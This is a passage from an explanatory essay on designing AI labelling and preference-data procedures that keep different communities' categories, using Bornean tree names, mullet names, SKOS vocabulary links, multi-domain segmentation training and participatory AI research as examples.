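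In 2016 the environmental scientist Kai Chan and colleagues argued that the two usual categories of nature's value, instrumental (its usefulness to people) and intrinsic (its worth apart from people), were incomplete. They added "relational values", which concern how people should live with nature, such as a duty to look after ancestral land. Researchers could then record such duties, but a survey that asks people to rate their duty to a river from one to five still treats that duty as a matter of degree.

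A larger dispute concerned IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of the world's biodiversity. Its full name ends in "Ecosystem Services", a term for the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water and pollination. In 2018 the ecologist Sandra Díaz and colleagues argued in *Science* for a broader term, "nature's contributions to people". They thought natural science and economics had dominated the older approach and left too little room for Indigenous and local knowledge. Their version had 18 general categories for comparing places but also allowed assessments to use a community's own categories.

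Defenders of "ecosystem services" replied that the older approach already included cultural benefits, and that a new name would confuse officials who had only just adopted the old one. Other critics thought the change was too small, because "contributions to people" still describes what nature does for humans and has no obvious place for what humans owe to nature. Both criticisms are mainly about the new name. Letting communities use their own categories was a more substantial change, because it did not depend on finding a word that suited everyone.

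### Do concrete choices avoid the problem?

Supporters of pairwise choices reasonably argue that the method avoids much of this problem, because a person can know which of two answers they would want their grandmother to receive without defining respect. If people choose between concrete outcomes, developers may not need to name any values, and a model can learn the pattern from those choices.

The reply works fairly well for the places with springs. People would choose a fully protected place over a half-protected one, and would have no preference between a half-protected place and an unprotected one. These choices are enough to show that water and access matter only together.

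A developer could still lose the information by fitting a model that is too simple. Suppose people compare each of the six possible pairs equally often, and split evenly when neither place has any value. If the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model that adds separate scores for water and access, the best fit predicts that 78% will choose a half-protected place over an unprotected one, when the true figure is 50%. Developers of language models usually predict choices with neural networks, which can in principle avoid this error by learning that two things matter only in combination.

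But people's choices reveal only what the options allow, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the options in AI training can be very narrow. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday chatbot requests, each with four possible answers. The researchers selected three answers to represent two opposite values and a balance between them, and the fourth was one model's ordinary answer. People's choices varied widely within every country.

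Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model answered the same request four times, on average only 15% of the sets of four included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. A grieving person who wanted comfort from their faith would often have been offered four secular answers, and whichever they chose would have looked like their preference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be less uniform, but the argument applies to any set of similar options.

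When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose substantially, to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons. But they measured the improvement on value dimensions taken from earlier international research, mainly the World Values Survey. They acknowledge that these dimensions do not cover all human values. The method also leaves the model to determine which kinds of diversity the answers include.

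Options can also leave out something that people need to know before they choose. If descriptions of the springs mention water and access but not who has the right to visit, people's choices won't show that this right matters, however many choices they make. Some people will also object to choosing at all, as they did with prices, but a screen that requires an answer will still record a preference from them.

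Concrete choices therefore remove the need for shared names, but someone still has to decide how the options differ. Zhang and colleagues compare a poor set of options to offering an apple and a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Community Alignment has a partial safeguard, because annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Someone who wants a mamey can at least say so in an explanation, but this helps only if the developer reads the explanations as well as counting the choices.

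## How could a labelling procedure keep more than one set of categories?

Someone whose category is missing can explain it in a comment, but a program that counts votes ignores comments. To keep the category, a team has to record it as a label. Suppose a botanist, some Iban speakers and some Malay speakers all want to use the same photographs of Bornean trees. They could agree on one label set and convert the others into it, link the sets without merging them, or label every photograph using more than one set.

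### One fish, converted both ways

The simplest option is a single label set with a crosswalk, a table that maps its labels to another set of categories. People in Siribinha call a small mullet saúna and a big one tainha, although both belong to one species. A hypothetical village would be a slightly harder case. Its people use "fry-fish" for the young of four equally common mullet species, which they catch in the mangrove and cook whole, and "big mullet" for the adults of all four.

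An annotator from the village labels a photograph "fry-fish", and the crosswalk has to turn this into a species. Entropy measures how much remains unknown:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each species has a probability, p, of ¼, so H is 4 × ¼ × 2, or 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions could settle that much uncertainty. A program that picks one of the species will be right a quarter of the time. If one species made up 70% of the young fish and the others 10% each, H would fall to about 1.36 bits. A program that always picked the common species would then be right 70% of the time, but it would never record the other three.

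Suppose a zoologist labels the same photograph with the correct species, and the crosswalk has to convert the species to a village name. If half the photographs of this species show young fish, the program has to guess between "fry-fish" and "big mullet", which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The species name also leaves out the mangrove and the cooking. Someone who converted "fry-fish" to a species and back, guessing each time, would recover the original name only half the time.

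A team can avoid much of this loss. A column for the fish's length would show which village name applies. The team could list all four species as possible matches in the crosswalk instead of choosing one. If the team also keeps the original label next to the converted one, a later user can undo a bad conversion.

### Links with different meanings

A plain crosswalk is a list of pairs, so a rough match looks the same as a perfect one. The Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for connecting vocabularies, has five kinds of link between categories in different lists.

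| Link | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People can swap the two in a wide range of searches | Gacici and the rufous crab-hawk |
| Close match | People can swap them in some searches | Kukue and the oriental cuckoo |
| Broader match | The other category is wider | From pingan to tarap |
| Narrower match | The other category is narrower | From tarap to pingan |
| Related match | The two are connected, but neither contains the other | A plant and the fish that is plentiful when it flowers |

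According to W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a program may chain exact matches but not close ones, because the errors could compound. Before 2022, for example, someone could reasonably have recorded the Bornean trees lumok and pingan as close matches for *A. odoratissimus*. A program that chained those two links would have treated lumok and pingan as the same tree.

SKOS has no link for two categories that partly overlap. For example, the Anindilyakwa category yukwurrijija and the biologists' falcon genus share only the black falcon. "Close match" would be too strong, and "related match" would not show that they share a bird. A team could define its own "overlaps" link, or link both categories to the black falcon.

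An absent link is ambiguous too, because it may mean that no equivalent exists or that nobody has looked for one. The team should record "no equivalent found" as an entry, with a description of the category and the name of whoever looked.

### Labelling the same photographs twice

With parallel label sets, each group labels the same items using its own list and instructions, and the team combines answers only within a group. In the earlier example, seven Malay speakers outvoted three Iban speakers on every tree. If the two groups had voted separately, each photograph of pingan would have had two labels, "tarap" and "pingan".

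Keeping more than one set of categories costs more. If a label costs 10 cents and each photograph needs three labels per set, every extra set adds $3,000 for 10,000 photographs. The team would also need a second test, since a test with one answer key can't measure how well a model uses the other set.

A cheaper plan is to label only a sample twice. Suppose Malay annotators label 400 photographs in the sample "tarap", and Iban annotators label 220 of these "lumok" and 180 "pingan". The team then knows that converting every tarap to lumok would be right only 55% of the time, and can decide whether that is good enough. The sample would also show whether the crosswalk was wrong, for instance if Malay annotators used another name for a few of the lumok.

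### Training one model on clashing lists

Researchers who combine collections of street photographs often find that the label sets conflict. A pickup counts as a truck in a collection called VIPER, a car in Vistas and a van in ADE20k. Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation*, trained models on such collections without relabelling any images. They split the labels into smaller classes that do not overlap, such as car, van, pickup and truck. VIPER's "truck" then means "truck or pickup", and Vistas's "car" means "car, van or pickup".

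The model predicts the small classes, and the training loss for each item depends on the total probability of the classes that its label covers:

loss = −ln(sum of the probabilities of the classes that the label covers)

The same method would suit the Bornean trees. Suppose a model assigns a photograph of a pingan probabilities of 20% for lumok, 70% for pingan and 10% for jackfruit. A Malay annotator has labelled the photograph "tarap", which covers both lumok and pingan. The loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, however the model divides that 90% between the two. If a crosswalk had converted "tarap" to "lumok", the loss would be −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and training would push the model towards lumok, the wrong tree.

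However, the model can't learn the difference from a "tarap" label. Bevandić and colleagues point out that a model cannot learn a small class if every label that covers it also covers one particular other class, so some of the photographs would need Iban labels. But a small class doesn't need its own label. VIPER's "truck" and Vistas's "car" overlap only on pickups, so a model trained on both collections can learn what a pickup is, although neither labels pickups separately.

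The researchers compared this method with a simpler one, in which the model has a separate output for each collection's list of categories. They combined Vistas first with WildDash 2, another collection of road scenes, and then with ADE20k, from a different domain. The scores below measure, out of 100, how well the predicted areas of an image overlap the labelled ones.

| Training | WildDash 2 | Vistas, with WildDash 2 | ADE20k | Vistas, with ADE20k |
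|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each collection alone | 50.6 | 46.4 | 35.7 | 46.4 |
| Separate outputs | 55.0 | 42.2 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| Shared smaller classes | 56.2 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 42.8 |

The shared classes beat separate outputs in all four columns. With a third pair, Vistas and Cityscapes, they were 1.6 points better on Vistas and 0.1 worse on Cityscapes. This direct evidence about different label sets is encouraging because it shows that a model can learn from several lists without anyone giving up a category. But training on Vistas alone gave the best Vistas results every time, so a community that already has plenty of labelled data might get a better model by training only on that data.

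Someone also has to work out how the lists overlap. *Automatic universal taxonomies for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) describes software that proposes overlaps and tests them by measuring how well a model then performs. The results were comparable to those from handmade mappings.

All these experiments used visible things, and the method works only if a model can tell the smaller classes apart from the image. A photograph of a fish, for example, does not show that people with wounds should avoid it. Giving each set of categories its own output might suit communities better than it suits a driverless car. Bevandić and colleagues object that separate outputs give no unified answer, which a car needs, but a plant app could ask users whose names they want.

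### Different answers from one list

In most research on training with several people's labels, the annotators all choose from the same list, and the model learns to predict who will give which answer. Such studies show whether a model can preserve disagreement, but not whether it can preserve a category missing from the list.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. They built a model with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator, then compared the majority vote of its predictions with the annotators' actual majority. The model scored 59.49 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. An ordinary model trained on the majority labels scored 57.32. The separate outputs added less than two minutes to a training run of about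 20 minutes.

Keeping the answers separate therefore took little extra work, and it helped slightly even when the aim was to predict the majority answer. The spread of the predicted answers also tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence, so a moderator could use it to find posts that need a person's judgment.

The results were weaker on a second dataset, in which 82 annotators had marked emotions. The new model beat the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 people who had each given more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped. Part of the difficulty was that annotators marked "fear" on only 1.6% of items on average, so someone who labelled 100 items would have supplied one or two examples.

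One possible remedy is to pool people by group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 5,002 Americans' ratings of how toxic comments were. They added components to the model that were shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve on modelling each person separately or on assigning people to groups at random. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour describes each member.

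Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, had more success with a network that sends each item through different parts depending on the annotator's demographics. On the larger collection from which Orlikowski and colleagues had drawn their sample, the network outperformed every comparison model in every demographic group. It did worse on a safety dataset where demographics predicted little. The comparison models had different designs, so comparing against them doesn't isolate the value of demographic information as well as comparing against random groups does.

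Neither result transfers easily to the Iban, because Iban speakers share two names, unlike people aged 25 to 34, who have no shared classification of trees. Pooling might work much better for groups whose members learned the same categories from one another, but these studies did not test that.

Researchers also disagree about how many labels each person has to give. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reports that the DisCo model performed poorly on datasets with few labels per annotator. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found no significant link between how many labels people had given and how well the algorithms predicted their answers. Which items people label may matter more. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites earlier work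 in which a small number of labels on highly controversial items were enough to outperform a general model. If a community has little time for labelling, a team should therefore probably use it on the items where groups are most likely to differ.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the algorithms performed worse for people who disagreed with others. On a scale from 0 to 100, each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the average squared error by about 250. They suggest that dataset creators who want high performance should work on guidelines that increase agreement. That would probably raise the performance score, but it could do so by teaching a minority to use the majority's categories, and the score wouldn't reveal whether this had happened.

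### Describe first, sort later

A team can also postpone writing the list of labels. People from each group first describe a few hundred items in their own words. The team then sorts the descriptions into categories, asks the same people whether the sorting is right, and only afterwards writes the list. The CALMA pilot worked roughly like this, and in its discussions two groups turned out to mean different things by "bias".

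Descriptions take longer to write than labels, and somebody still has to sort them. A language model can do a first sort quickly, but it may group two descriptions just because they share a word. The team should therefore keep the original wording, as the PRISM researchers did.

Even a well-designed list of categories should let annotators answer "no category fits". This should be separate from "I can't tell", because it indicates a problem with the list rather than with the photograph. Suppose annotators choose "no category fits" for only 2% of all photographs, but nearly all of those answers come from three Iban annotators looking at pingan. The overall figure looks negligible, and the team will find the pattern only if it counts the answers by annotator and by item. The team also must not dock anyone's pay for choosing this answer.

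"Not to be labelled" is a third answer, for something that the annotator recognises but thinks the dataset should not name. These answers need not disrupt training. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues calculated their model's loss only from the labels that existed, so an item that one person had not labelled added nothing to the loss for that person's output. But a refusal can reveal information. If every refusal on a map falls on the same hill, anyone with the data can guess that the hill is important, so the team should delete such items instead of storing the refusals.

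### Who assigned the label, and on what terms?

Two labels on one photograph are of little use if nobody knows where they came from. W3C warns that links between vocabularies do not replace records of provenance. A useful record might show that the label "pingan" came from the second version of the Iban list, that two annotators chose it from the photograph alone, and that they agreed to its use in forest surveys. A botanist who doubted the label could then ask what the annotators had seen. If the Iban list changed, the team could find every label that needed checking.

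Someone still has to enforce the terms, but a community can cite them when it objects to how its data is used. Azin and colleagues report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada has strict policies against unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

### The case for one common list

A single list is still useful for comparing regions, as health ministries do with disability. It is also cheaper to build, test and correct, and mistakes in it are easier to find because everyone uses the same words.

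Safety can also require a single list. A driverless car has to stop for a person lying in the road, whoever labelled the photographs. This argument is strong, but it covers fewer categories than it might seem to. An image labelled "person in the road" can also carry any number of other labels. And people who accept a common rule can still contribute cases that the people who wrote it missed. The client in Miceli and Posada's study who would not have counted "kick the latinos out" as hateful needed a wider definition, which could still have been the same for everyone.

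The most awkward problem is that small groups often have too little data. Only 23 of Orlikowski and colleagues' 5,002 annotators were non-binary. The average score for predicting their answers was between 56 and 58 under all three versions of the model, with standard deviations of 6 to 7.5 points, compared with about half a point for men. A team could not tell from such noisy scores whether a separate model served non-binary annotators better or worse.

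Xu and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by asking a language model to answer as a person with given demographics. Its answers matched real annotators' moderately well. This seems risky for a small community with its own categories, because the model would be filling in the views of the people its training data covers least. It would be safer to keep a small group's labels without training on them, and to give the model the group's definitions and a few examples when someone needs those categories. Current models can often use a category that a user has just explained.

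### Can participation keep up with scale?

Working with communities takes more time than AI companies usually allow. The Inuit taxonomy behind IKTRACE took nearly two years to develop. A company whose chatbot serves speakers of hundreds of languages could not repeat that with every community before each release.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that more time would not be enough. When a project has one task, such as matching donated food with people who need it, a team can find out who is affected and ask them about specific choices. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt for particular tasks. Because it has no fixed task, nobody can list the people it will affect or the harms they should discuss. The researchers call this limit on people's influence a "participatory ceiling".

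One ranking of existing participation efforts has four levels: consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. Having annotators compare a chatbot's answers counts only as consultation, because the developer has already decided what "better" means. Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public voted on principles, counts as inclusion, but its participants had no guarantee of how their votes would affect the model.

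Smaller projects often do little better. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that most participatory AI projects consult people about separate details but do not let them make the main design decisions. Researchers running these projects often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some used stand-ins for participants, including algorithms.

Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer, which they call a "subfloor", between the foundation model and its applications. There, people in a field such as reproductive health would build shared data, tools and rules that developers could reuse in products such as a fertility chatbot. In the Bornean tree example, speakers of Iban, Dusun and Malay could work with botanists to maintain one set of linked lists for every forest survey and plant app in the region. Nobody would have to agree on categories for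 the whole world or explain lumok and pingan to each new company.

The idea fits the problem of categories well, but Suresh and colleagues illustrate it with cases from medicine, finance and journalism and do not test it. They also acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the foundation model's limitations. A company could still use the foundation model directly and ignore the shared lists.

The conflict between participation and scale may not be permanent. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, argue that it depends on investment. Companies have spent heavily on the infrastructure that lets commercial AI operate at a large scale, and participation has had no comparable funding. *Participatory AI* (2025) adds that some participatory projects have already grown beyond a single locality. The argument is plausible for labels because much of the work lasts. A list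 of tree names may need revising every few years, but not with every new model. However, Young and colleagues also note that companies tend to choose which public to consult, while participatory projects let communities define themselves, and more funding would not make a company give up that choice.

In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, Moats (2024) comments on a programme in which OpenAI funded experiments in gathering public input. Moats challenges the assumptions that such work should produce abstract principles, that people should agree on them and that the participants should be representative. Without those assumptions, a team can ask a few people who know the forest about particular trees, perhaps with no technology company involved. This approach suits a label set for one region, but it helps less with a chatbot that everyone uses, because somebody still has to choose its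 defaults.

### A rule of thumb

Before choosing a procedure, a team can ask people from each group to label the same few hundred items in their own words.

One shared set of categories is enough if the groups' categories match almost one to one on the items being labelled, and if labellers in every group rarely choose "no category fits". Photographs of large mammals in one forest would probably meet both conditions. A shared set is also the right choice for a rule that has to apply to everyone.

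A crosswalk is enough if one group's categories fit inside the other's and the team mostly needs to convert from the finer list to the coarser one, as from pingan to tarap. It can also work if the categories differ by something the team can record, such as the length of a fish. In either case, a wrong conversion should do little harm.

The team needs separate sets if categories in one set only partly overlap those in another, or if they depend on something the item doesn't show, such as who may use a plant. It also needs them if a wrong conversion could hurt someone, or if a community has refused to let anyone convert its categories.

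When the choice is unclear, separate labels are the safer default. A program can quickly merge 10,000 lumok and pingan labels into "tarap", but someone who knows the trees would have to look at every photograph to split them again.
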